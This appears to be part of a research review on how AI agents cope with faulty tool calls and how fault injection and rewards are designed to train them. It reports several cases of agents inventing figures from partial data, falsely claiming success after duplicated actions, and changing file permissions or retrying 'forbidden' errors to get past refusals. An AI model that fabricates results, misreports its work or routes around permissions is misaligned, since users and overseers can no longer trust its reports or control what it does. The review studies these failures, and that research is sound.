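Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data, in 38.3% of runs. That figure is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, the reply contained nothing to cut or change and stayed intact. In one case the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows", although the true figure was $48,750. Malformed output led to fabrication in 16.4% of runs. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents reported the failure honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%.

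Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the damaged data when it first sees it and bases its answer on it. As evidence, they report that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs with three or more retries of a visibly failing call, but in 20.7% of runs with at most one. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a truncated reply never fails visibly, so every run with partial data falls into the low-retry group whatever the agent does.

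A second experiment, by Kaynar and colleagues, isolates the cause better because it kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same and varied only the content of the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, in 19.8% after an empty one and in 16.0% after an explicit denial. Their broader claim that the fault matters more than the model is true, but the difference is small. The type of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%.

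Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. He injected one fault into each run of 24 multi-turn tasks: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a plausible but wrong value. He then compared the results with clean runs. He ran 1,920 trials with six models and excluded those in which the fault did not take effect, which left 1,694 for analysis, including the clean runs.

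Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, with almost no difference between the three types. They treated a wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of clean trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may be false alarms. A language model judged detection from what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing.

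Recovery followed a different pattern. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched in only 63.3% of cases, and against that baseline only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Recovery with wrong values was 60.4%, but a wrong value can make the agent's answer to the user wrong without changing the system's state, and a verifier that checks only the final database would miss that error.

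In AgentCheck, Mazumder and Lia found that five agent configurations handled faulty data worse than other tool faults. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, errors, denied permissions and changed data formats, but only 48% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, with the year attached. Three of the five agents presented it as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the faulty-data scenarios and adapted many of the others from existing benchmarks, so the size of the gap partly reflects how difficult they made the scenarios.

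Simple remedies do little about silent faults. With automatic retries, the weakest agent in AgentCheck passed all ten timeout scenarios instead of three, but it still passed only three or four of the ten with stale data. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7% but left it at about 40% with partial data. Kraishan told agents to check every result, but this did not help them notice more faults. A stronger model that supervised the agent, with programs to check its figures, lowered fabrication with partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A sum of truncated rows matches the rows the agent received, so such a check finds nothing wrong. These failures justify training better than timeouts do, because a few lines of ordinary code can handle timeouts.

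### Do larger and newer models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues tested the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on 25 tasks, using the fault mix from their bug reports. Each model ran in three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. With 450 runs per condition, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, a loss of 60%. Most runs still finished, but their scores fell by 57%, so agents usually delivered a worse answer instead of crashing. Most of the faults were permanent and probably made some tasks impossible, so the 60% loss combines unavoidable losses with poor handling.

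The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.39 to 0.37, is too wide to rule out a useful advantage or a disadvantage. The larger model also met more faults per run, 4.6 against 3.9, and both models had the same short context window, which limits how much text a model can consider at once. The framework may matter more than size. Agents in LangChain lost the least, but they met 2.3 faults per run, against 8.6 in the framework that kept making new plans, so LangChain's advantage may come from handling errors better or from exposing agents to fewer of them.

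In AgentRobustBench, execution errors cause a larger drop in LoopTool's score at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion, while MUA-RL's drop is about the same at both sizes. Each drop has a margin of error of about seven points, so the smaller differences between sizes mean little. The results suggest that size does not reliably reduce the drop, but they do not show that larger models are more fragile. A small drop can also be misleading, because a weak model solves fewer tasks to begin with. Llama-3.2-3B has one of the smallest drops after execution errors, 17.4 points, mainly because it solves only 51.8% of the clean tasks.

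In absolute terms, stronger models often do better. In an experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B recovered more often and fabricated less than the 8B version. DeepSeek-V4, the strongest agent tested, fabricated least, but still did so at a rate of 27.2% with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so skill at recovery does not guarantee honesty about failure. The experiment did not test the most capable systems as agents, and used Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade the answers.

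The evidence on whether reasoning helps agents handle faults is mixed. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Yet when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The two results may be compatible, because a model that deliberates privately can notice a fault without mentioning it, and Kraishan's measure would miss that.

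A more capable model also has more ways to respond to a fault. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after denied access rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. They count changing the permissions as a successful recovery. AgentCheck would count it as a failure, because an agent passes its denied-permission scenario only if it reports the problem and attempts no workaround.

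## How can a fault be injected without corrupting the reward?

Whoever writes the verifier decides whether an agent that changes a file's permissions has recovered well or broken a rule, and training makes the agent more likely to do whatever the verifier rewards. An injected fault can distort that reward. Suppose the order lookup fails for the whole episode and no other tool supplies the same information. An agent that reports the failure and passes the customer to a human has acted sensibly, but it scores 0 because the database never reaches the correct final state. If the fault instead disappears on the next call, an agent that retries every failing call without reading the error scores 1.

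Purely random faults mix these two cases. If each call has an independent 40% chance of a fault, a call and its first two repeats are all faulty 6.4% of the time. The same decision to retry then scores high in most rollouts and low in others by luck.

### Deciding in advance what remains possible

In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues remove much of this luck by fixing the solvability of each training episode before it starts. The injector assigns one of three scenarios:

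| Scenario | Tools blocked for the whole episode | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry works | None | Repeat the failed call |
| Switch needed | One of several equivalent tools | Use another of them |
| Nothing works | Every tool that could complete the task | Stop and hand over to a human |

Random faults still affect 40% of calls to the other tools, with explicit faults in 26% and silent faults in 14%. The explicit faults are timeouts, rate limits, server errors, malformed replies, authentication errors and changed data formats. The silent ones are partial, stale and factually wrong data. Random faults are limited to five per episode and two in a row on any one tool, so bad luck alone cannot make a tool fail indefinitely and a solvable episode impossible.

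A switch is possible only if a second route exists, so Chen and colleagues add five tools to the shop's 16. One finds a product by name instead of by its identifier, and another lists all of a customer's orders at once. The substitutes are not exact, since the second tool returns only summaries of the orders. Whether the reward is fair therefore depends on the predefined list of equivalent tools. If the list omits a route, an agent may complete a task deemed impossible and still receive the full reward, which does no harm. If the list wrongly treats two tools as equivalent, the injector can block the only real route, and the agent loses reward for a failure it could not avoid.

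Silent faults are solvable only in a weaker sense, since an agent that reasonably believes its tools will sometimes lose reward for it.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used a simpler rule for LongCat, its open model with 560 billion parameters. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers inject only noise that leaves the task solvable, to avoid misleading rewards. The noise includes ambiguous users, failing tools and partial results. The model trained with noise scored 67.1% on a noisy version of τ²-bench, against 62.2% without it, and 20.5% on a noisy version of VitaBench, against 13.3%. Scores on the clean versions rose by about one point. The rule keeps the reward simple, but a model trained only on solvable tasks gets no practice in giving up.

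An environment can also contain unintended faults. Meituan's engineers, who generate environments automatically, found that adding tools carelessly left the databases inconsistent. Valid calls then failed, and the verifier marked correct solutions as wrong. The engineers now add a tool only if the data it depends on already exists, and they check that the verifier accepts any working sequence of tools. This second check matters for fault injection because an agent that switches tools will not follow the expected sequence.

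### A reward that pays nothing for stopping

Chen and colleagues use one formula for completed tasks and another for the rest:

completed: R = E × P

not completed: R = 0.3 × (required actions carried out / all required actions) × P

The efficiency factor E equals 1 for episodes of up to 12 turns and falls by 0.02 for each further turn, to a minimum of 0.3. P penalizes repetition by dropping to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes the call four times.

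If a customer's request requires only an address change, an item exchange and an order cancellation, an agent that does all three in 17 turns receives 0.90. An agent that does two and hands over the third receives 0.20, or 0 if it first made the same failing call four times. Partial credit is given because, without it, all attempts at the same task would have scored the same for 38% of the training tasks, and the model would have learned nothing from those tasks.

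The two-fault limit encourages an agent to try the same tool three times, and the repetition penalty weakens that incentive. A third attempt succeeds but halves the reward, which is still far better than failing but worse than switching to another tool after the second error.

In the "nothing works" scenario, the agent cannot pass the benchmark's check, so even a perfect response earns only partial credit. The algorithm makes this worse by scoring each group of eight clean and eight faulty attempts at the same task against a common mean. Suppose all eight clean attempts succeed and earn 1, while all eight faulty attempts end in a sensible handover and earn 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each handover has an advantage of −1, and training makes it less likely.

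Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because they feared it would teach the agent to stop too early. Simple arithmetic supports the concern. In the last phase of their training, a quarter of the faulty episodes are impossible. If a correct stop earned 1, an agent that always stopped immediately would average 0.25 on faulty episodes. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model completes about 20% of solvable tasks with faults, so if it never stopped early, it would average only about 0.15, ignoring partial credit. An agent that tried every route before stopping would beat both, but a training algorithm could easily settle on stopping immediately before it found that strategy.

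A narrower reward might avoid this. The verifier could reward stopping only when the episode is impossible and the agent has tried the blocked tools, and reward it less than completing a task. It could check both conditions against the injector's records. Chen and colleagues did not test such a scheme. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes AgentAbstain, a benchmark that pairs tasks on which an agent should act with variants on which it should not. Such pairs would at least show whether a reward for stopping had made the agent too reluctant to act.

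In the actual training run, the share of episodes that ended in a handover rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after impossible tasks were added. That share includes unjustified handovers, and the training prompt contained an instruction to hand over once other options had failed. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that the model learned when to stop.

### What the training achieved

Chen and colleagues first measured how much faults reduce the success rates of models without special training. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and success rates fell by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points in 69 of the 70 combinations. The exception was a gain of six points on a set of only 50 tasks, which may be chance. These tests used solvable episodes because the benchmarks give no credit for stopping, so the losses cannot be explained by the injector making tasks impossible.

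They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on 402 unseen retail tasks. They also tested adding advice to the prompt, a method they call Bayesian Tool Memory. The advice consists of a list of substitute tools, rules such as "retry at least once", and estimates of how often an episode still succeeds after a given error from a given tool. The table gives success rates in percent.

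| Model | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Untrained, with advice | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained, with advice | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Training alone raised success with the original tools by 6.3 points, while the advice alone raised it by 16.8 points without changing the model. With both, the robustness gap shrank from about 44 points to 23. The gains followed the same order in an 8-billion-parameter model, with 4.1 points from training, 6.0 from advice and 8.1 from both. Retesting the smaller model with different random seeds changed the scores by only one or two points, but each model was trained only once, so a second training run might give a different gain.

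Chen and colleagues also updated the advice's estimates after each test episode according to whether the benchmark scored the episode as a success, feedback that a deployed agent may lack. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 retail tasks, the untrained model scored 23.2% with no advice, 37.8% with advice but no updates, and 41.6% with both. Most of the benefit therefore came from the fixed list of substitutes and rules. A company could write such a list for its own tools in an afternoon, so the advice is an obvious thing to try before any training.

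Dividing the held-out results by type of fault shows where each method helped. The figures are success rates in percent with the original tools:

| Fault | Untrained | Untrained, with advice | Trained, with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Rate limit | 15.2 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Malformed reply | 11.5 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Authentication error | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
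| Changed data format | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Partial data | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Stale data | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Wrong facts | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

Advice helped most with timeouts, server errors and other faults where retrying is a good response. Training added the most, 10 to 13 points each, for authentication errors, changed formats and wrong facts. Many episodes contain several kinds of fault, so the rows overlap and the differences between them are only suggestive. The untrained model does better with silent faults than with errors, perhaps because many retail tasks can be finished correctly without the altered value.

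The gain is smaller when faults are rarer. When 95% of calls were clean, the untrained model already reached 53.2%, and training with advice raised that to 62.2%. This nine-point gain probably reflects ordinary conditions better than the headline gain of 20.7 points.

### An ambiguous comparison

Chen and colleagues also report that "standard fine-tuning alone does not improve robustness". They base this on two simpler versions of the model, tested on the full set of tasks with faults and the original tools. The version trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 24.0% and the one trained by GRPO scored 23.0%, against 23.2% for the untrained model.

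The interpretation of this result depends on whether the two simpler versions were trained with injected faults, which neither the paper nor its appendix specifies. The appendix gives full settings, including the mix of clean and faulty rollouts, only for the main method. According to the caption of the comparison, the simpler versions did not have the advice at test time. If they trained on clean episodes, the result means that practice with working tools does not prepare a model for broken ones, which is unsurprising. If they trained on faulty episodes, fault injection achieves almost nothing unless the model also receives advice during training. That would be a much more important finding, and it would count against simpler training environments.

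The words "standard" and "vanilla" suggest clean training. But Chen and colleagues say they introduced the advice because a model exploring on its own usually recovers from faults too rarely to learn from doing so, which would fit training with faults. Either way, the comparison is weak. About 70% of the 1,339 tasks had been available for training, yet neither simple version did better than the untrained model even without faults. If a model has not improved on clean versions of its own training tasks, its results are little help in judging which kind of training builds robustness.

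The missing experiment is a comparison between a model trained on clean episodes and one trained on faulty episodes, both without advice. The 6.3-point gain does not substitute for this comparison, because the model that achieved it had advice throughout training and was tested without it.

### When the reply is lost

Repeating a failed call is safe in Bench2Robust, but after a real timeout the agent knows only that no answer arrived. The request may never have reached the server, it may have succeeded without the confirmation getting back, or the server may still be working on it.

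The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The server acts on each label at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The table shows how many times a customer pays if an agent tries to make one charge and the request times out:

| What the agent does | Request never arrived | Charge made, reply lost | Charge still in progress |
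| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the request without a key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks for the charge, repeats if it is missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeats the request with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Checking before repeating the request fails if the charge is still in progress. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this, because until a delayed charge appears, it looks exactly like a request that never arrived. An agent that always completes the task when a request never arrives must repeat the request at some point. If the original was only delayed and arrives after that, the customer pays twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

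Li tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a simulation of six services. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the request was still in progress. Each task told the models to do everything exactly once, which made them more careful than usual.

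Changing the tools had a larger effect than changing the model. When Li let every write accept a key, agents used one in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But software that automatically repeats failed calls lowered the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%, because it resent requests that had already succeeded without giving the model a chance to check. So a few lines of retry code can safely handle timeouts for lookups, but payments also need keys.

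Xu's experiments with lost and delayed replies show the same dependence on the receiving system. Simple agent software duplicated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the action changed a status, and the target allowed the change only from the expected earlier status, so it rejected the second request. The full design, which labels each action and checks the target after a failure, again produced no duplicates, but it ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version.

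An injector can imitate a lost reply by running the call, discarding the answer and returning the same timeout message as when the call did not run. This changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose half of the timed-out charges went through and half never ran, and the verifier requires exactly one charge. Retrying without checking then succeeds half the time, and so does doing nothing, but checking first always succeeds. In Bench2Robust, the timed-out call has never run, so retrying without checking always works. Checking first works too, but it takes an extra turn, which lowers the reward by 0.02 in an episode longer than 12 turns. The reward therefore slightly discourages the check that prevents double charges.

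A request still in progress can also make a task unsolvable. If the tool accepts no idempotency key and gives no limit on the delay, an agent cannot guarantee that it will complete the task exactly once, so it should ask someone or report the outcome as uncertain. Li's environment allows both. Agents were most likely to respond this way when they could not check whether the request had succeeded. In that condition, they asked the human operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated only 13% of writes, fewer than when they could check and trusted what they saw. A verifier that accepts only a completed task would train agents not to ask or report uncertainty.

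### Scoring the decision as well as the result

A database can end in the correct state even if the agent made a bad decision. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the balance is correct, but Li still counts a duplicate because the customer paid twice. His verifier checks a log of every completed action. An environment where replies can be lost also needs such a log.

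Even a full log does not show whether a retry was safe or just lucky. Liu and colleagues therefore judge whether the agent had grounds to retry. They accept a retry if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the original request ended without effect and cannot take effect later. They then replay the agent's decision in every situation consistent with what it saw. Scoring agents only on duplicates would reward one that never retries, while scoring them only on the final state would reward unjustified retries that happen to work.

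In one test by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a valid key for a timed-out request, but the prompt also listed a useless key under the name "Candidate recovery key". In 40 decisions, the model retried safely 10 times, retried with the useless key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. The researchers then replayed each decision in three situations. The safe retries each produced the right result in all three, for 30 correct outcomes, while the retries with the useless key each did so in one, for 11. Over a quarter of the correct outcomes therefore came from retries that the model had no grounds to make. When the useless key had a neutral name, the model retried safely in 39 of 40 cases.

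Replaying decisions would remove a source of luck from training. If the request happens to get lost before arriving in every rollout of a GRPO group, reckless retries earn as much reward as careful ones. Mixing the situations within a group would remove some of that luck with less compute.

### Lessons that a careless reward can teach

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, documents a case of endless retrying. A simulated customer asked only for the status of an order. The agent, running on Grok 4.6, asked for a PIN it did not need, and the customer made one up. The agent submitted the PIN 18 times, and the system rejected it each time. The agent also looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it never told the customer before the episode ran out of time. The customer's invented PIN contributed to the failure, and nothing links the agent's behaviour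 to a particular training reward.

When Chen and colleagues removed a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour in Bench2Robust, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with a repetition rate above 80%. Their penalty for identical calls is a sensible precaution, but an agent could probably evade it by changing an argument slightly each time. The penalty could also punish an agent that has good reason to check repeatedly whether a slow job has finished.

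Agents also falsely claim success. In Li's experiment, they reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. These models had not trained in his environment, so they already had this habit, like the habit of inventing answers that Kaynar and colleagues recorded. Careless rewards probably strengthen it, though this is an inference. Under Bench2Robust's formula, an agent that completes two of three jobs receives 0.20 whether it admits that the third failed or claims that it succeeded, so it has no incentive to be honest. Li requires a final report with a status and a list of uncertain actions, which a program compares with the log. A training reward could use the same comparison to penalize a false claim more than an admitted failure.

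The evidence that agents confuse refusals with outages is less direct. When an outage stops a tool from doing what the agent asks, looking for another route is usually right. But a refusal means that someone has decided the agent may not do it, so another route to the same end may be what the rule is meant to prevent. Bench2Robust draws authentication and "forbidden" errors at random, like timeouts, and they usually disappear on the next call. Its prompt advises the model to retry after any failure and then try a substitute tool. An agent that follows this advice after a "forbidden" error will often complete the task and receive the full reward. Training also added about ten points in episodes with authentication errors, one of its larger gains.

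Such an environment plausibly teaches agents to treat refusals as temporary obstacles, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether their model does this when a refusal is genuine. The gain may only reflect useful persistence with a flaky login service. In the documented case of the 18 rejected PINs, an agent treated a refusal as something to retry but did not get around it.

Designers can avoid the risk without waiting for better evidence. An expired login can remain a fault that the agent fixes by renewing the login. A denied permission should stay denied for the whole episode, whatever route the agent takes to the same action, and the verifier should give no credit for a result the agent was not allowed to produce. Deployed systems can also enforce permissions outside the model. When Xu's software checked authority before sending each action, it stopped all 100 unauthorized actions, while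 the version without the check let all 100 through. The simplest version with the check ran as fast as the one without it.

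## How do agents learn from a mixture of clean and faulty episodes?

A correct reward helps only if some of the agent's attempts earn it. If a model never tries listing all of a customer's orders when the order lookup is down, reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reinforce. Developers can avoid this by giving the model examples of recoveries to copy. They can also let it practise with tools that work in some attempts and fail in others, and add hints that make a recovery more likely.

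### Copying recoveries

Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built a set of more than 50,000 episodes to teach models by imitation how to recover from failed tool calls. They injected failures into ToolBench, a public collection of recorded tool-use episodes. A program cut off each episode that contained a failure at the first failed call, and GPT-5 wrote a new ending in which the agent recovers, with the tag "Recovery:" before each corrective step. Episodes without a failure received an ordinary ending.

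GPT-5 worked from a dictionary of about 55 failures, each with a recommended response. After a server error, the agent should retry, waiting longer each time, and report the problem if three or four attempts fail. After a "forbidden" error, it should stop at once and report that it lacks permission. Imitation can teach this difference directly, whereas Bench2Robust rewards an agent for getting past either error.

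The training objective has two terms:

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec

The first term is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the text of the examples. The second is the same loss computed only on text that follows a "Recovery:" tag. If λ were 1, a word in a corrective step would count twice as much as any other word. Corrective steps take up only part of an episode, so without the second term the ordinary steps could dominate training.

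When a call fails at test time, the software also finds the most similar failure in the dictionary, and the trained agent carries out the recommended response. The table shows the effects of this lookup and of training separately, as the percentage of failures each model recovered from on the researchers' own test set.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful episodes | Trained on recoveries, no lookup | Trained on recoveries, with lookup |
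| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Training on recoveries added 29 to 40 points over training on successful episodes for three of the models, but nothing for Llama. The lookup then added another 15 to 31 points and accounts for half of the paper's headline result, Gemma's rise from 32.8% to 89.7%. A rival system without recovery training, but with access to the recommended responses 70% of the time, reached 76.3% with Gemma, which is better than the trained model without the lookup. Similarly, in Bench2Robust, written advice improved results more than training did.

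These figures probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5 wrote the example recoveries, simulated the tools during the tests and graded the outcomes, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. A model that has learned to recover the way GPT-5 does has an advantage when GPT-5 is the grader. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of tasks the full Gemma model completed, 78.4% in one place and 87.4% in another.

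Imitation also gives the model little practice with the situations that its own mistakes create, because the examples begin with recorded episodes and GPT-5 writes the continuations.

### Practising with some tools broken

Reinforcement learning provides that practice because the model learns from its own attempts. NoisyAgent is the clearest test of whether this training should include faults. NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust come from different teams, although both lead authors are named Chen.

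The paper uses four kinds of tool noise. A tool call can return an error, an incomplete answer, a misleading answer with wrong or inconsistent information, or a redundant answer with unnecessary detail. Three more kinds affect the simulated user, who may be ambiguous, change or contradict earlier wishes, or add irrelevant information, and the appendix lists a fourth, requests outside the agent's scope. A language model sets the user's manner before the episode and alters some tool replies during it.

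The model attempts each task many times, and at most half of those attempts contain noise. Training begins without noise, and the noise increases once the model does almost as well with it as without it. The update rule is GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and a separately trained language model assigns rewards using a rubric for each task.

The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over six kinds of customer-service and booking tasks. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench and the clean ones from τ²-bench and VitaBench.

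| Model and training | Noisy tests | Clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean attempts only | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean and noisy attempts | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean attempts only | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, clean and noisy attempts | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Clean training, in which the tools worked, raised scores on the noisy tests by six or seven points. Adding noise raised them by a further 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one, so most of the total improvement came from clean training. But clean training also widened the smaller model's robustness gap from 4.5 points to 6.6, and adding noise narrowed it to 4.1.

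Scores on clean tests rose too, by 1.3 and 1.8 points. These gains are small but appear in all six kinds of task for both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learn more general skills because noise makes the tasks harder.

All the models in this comparison were trained on tasks from the six domains that the tests cover. The comparison between training with and without noise is still fair, but the scores may not carry over to other domains.

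Training with noise also changed how Qwen3-8B behaved. On noisy retail tasks, it made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 after clean training, but wrote about twice as much text to the user. In one episode, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders. The untrained model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then recommended desk lamps, discussed student discounts, and never processed the returns. The trained model processed both returns immediately.

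In 78% of the 23 tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model gathered the information but never took the final step. Because the comparison is with an untrained model, ordinary training without noise might also have corrected this habit.

### When noise makes training worse

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed and tested it on food-delivery tasks:

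| Training | Noisy delivery tasks | Clean delivery tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |

The model trained with noise in every attempt did worse than the one trained without noise, even on noisy tasks. The difference on noisy tasks could be chance, since scores of 13.25 and 16.00 correspond to 53 and 64 successes in 400 attempts. The clean tasks give stronger evidence, because training without noise raised the clean score by 7.5 points, while training with noise in every attempt raised it by only one. The model had barely learned the ordinary work, and it had not gained skill at handling noise in exchange.

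The paper's explanation is that uncontrolled noise destabilizes training. A shortage of successful attempts may contribute, but the untrained model succeeds on the noisy tests almost as often as on the clean ones, so successes would be scarce only if the training noise was much harsher than the test noise. Removing the clean attempts probably also disabled the schedule, which compares clean and noisy results to decide when to add noise. Losing the schedule cannot explain most of the drop in performance, because training at a fixed difficulty with clean attempts in the mixture still reached 20.00.

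The experiment suggests that developers should keep a good share of clean attempts in the mixture. It covers one model and one kind of task, and it does not identify the best share.

### Rules mined from failures

A final reward gives little information about which step of a long episode went wrong. In Agent-Reflex, Dong and colleagues try to supply that information in three stages that combine imitation and reinforcement learning.

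The first stage collects recovery rules. Nine models, with 4 to 284 billion parameters, attempted 60 tasks in each of 557 environments, where each tool reply had a 20% chance of becoming an error. One of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and condensed the differences into 1,170 rules, about two per environment. One rule, for a hotel-booking service, is to treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment. Another, for a database service, is to read a record again after changing it.

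In the second stage, Qwen3-8B uses the rules to produce examples for its own training, in three ways:

- **Local repair.** The software restores the environment to its state just before the first mistake in a failed episode. The model continues from there with the relevant rule in its prompt.
- **Fresh start.** The model begins the task again with the rule in its prompt, which helps if the original plan was wrong.
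- **User correction.** A simulated user turns the rule into an ordinary message, such as a direct correction or a partial hint. Some of the advice is deliberately wrong, so that the model does not learn to obey every correction.

Dong and colleagues keep an attempt only if the verifier accepts the result. They then delete the rule from the prompt, so the model learns to follow it without being given it. They keep the user's messages because a deployed agent would also receive them. The training set has 54,000 episodes, including the model's ordinary successes. Unlike PALADIN's examples, these episodes use text that the trained model generated, and a verifier has confirmed that each one completes the task.

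The third stage is reinforcement learning on 2,500 tasks from EnvScaler, an earlier collection of generated environments. The model attempts each task eight times, twice with injected faults, and never sees a rule. Afterwards, the training software calculates how the rule would have changed the probability of each token, a word or part of a word, that the model wrote:

Δ = log p(token with the rule in the prompt) − log p(token without it)

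weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Suppose the first token of a retry had a probability of 0.2 and the rule would have raised it to 0.6. If the constant β is 1, the token's weight is 0.75. A token whose probability the rule would have lowered from 0.6 to 0.2 has a weight of 0.25, and one that the rule does not affect has a weight of 0.5. An extra term in the objective makes every token more likely in proportion to its weight. This term therefore gives a sensible retry some support even if the episode later fails for another reason, which GRPO alone cannot do.

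The extra calculation requires no additional episodes, and the agent does not need the rules after training. But the calculation works only if the rules are good, because the term favours whatever a rule recommends, even when the recommendation did not help in that episode.

The resulting model, Agent-Reflex, averaged 58.6 on five benchmarks with working tools, compared with 40.2 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 53.6 for the next-best model of similar size. On AgentNoiseBench it scored 29.1, compared with 12.3 for the untrained model and 25.9 for NoisyAgent. Agent-Reflex scored higher than NoisyAgent on the τ²-bench part (45.9 to 37.6) but lower on the VitaBench part (12.3 to 14.2). NoisyAgent had the advantage of being trained in the tested domains.

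Much of the improvement is general skill. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered the trained model's score from 62.1 to 38.4, a robustness gap of 23.7 points, and the untrained model's score from 26.2 to 14.1, a gap of 12.1. Because the trained model's clean score was much higher, the share of the clean score that each model kept under noise is a fairer measure. That share was 54% for the untrained model and 62% for the trained one.

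Dong and colleagues also removed one component at a time and retested the model on AgentNoiseBench. Removing the local-repair examples lowered its score by 4.6 points on the τ²-bench part and 3.4 on the VitaBench part, more than removing the token-level guidance did (2.2 and 2.8). None of these tests removed the injected faults, so they do not show how much the faults contributed.

Changing the share of faulty attempts from 25% had little effect on Agent-Reflex in the range that Dong and colleagues tried. The share mattered a great deal in NoisyAgent, perhaps partly because its extreme case had no clean attempts. Agent-Reflex may also be less sensitive to the mixture because it begins reinforcement learning with a model that has already learned by imitation to recover from faults.

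### Scoring the attempts together or separately

GRPO and its variants compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so a developer who mixes clean and faulty attempts has to decide whether to group them together or separately. In NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues calculate one average for the clean attempts and another for the noisy ones. Dong and colleagues calculate a single average across clean and faulty attempts, as Bench2Robust does.

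Suppose an agent attempts a task four times with working tools and earns 1, 1, 1 and 0, then four times with faults and earns 1, 0, 0 and 0. Over all eight attempts, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Scored separately, the clean attempts have a mean of 0.75 and the faulty ones a mean of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43 in each set. The advantages are then:

| Attempt | Scored together | Scored separately |
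| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with working tools | +1.00 | +0.58 |
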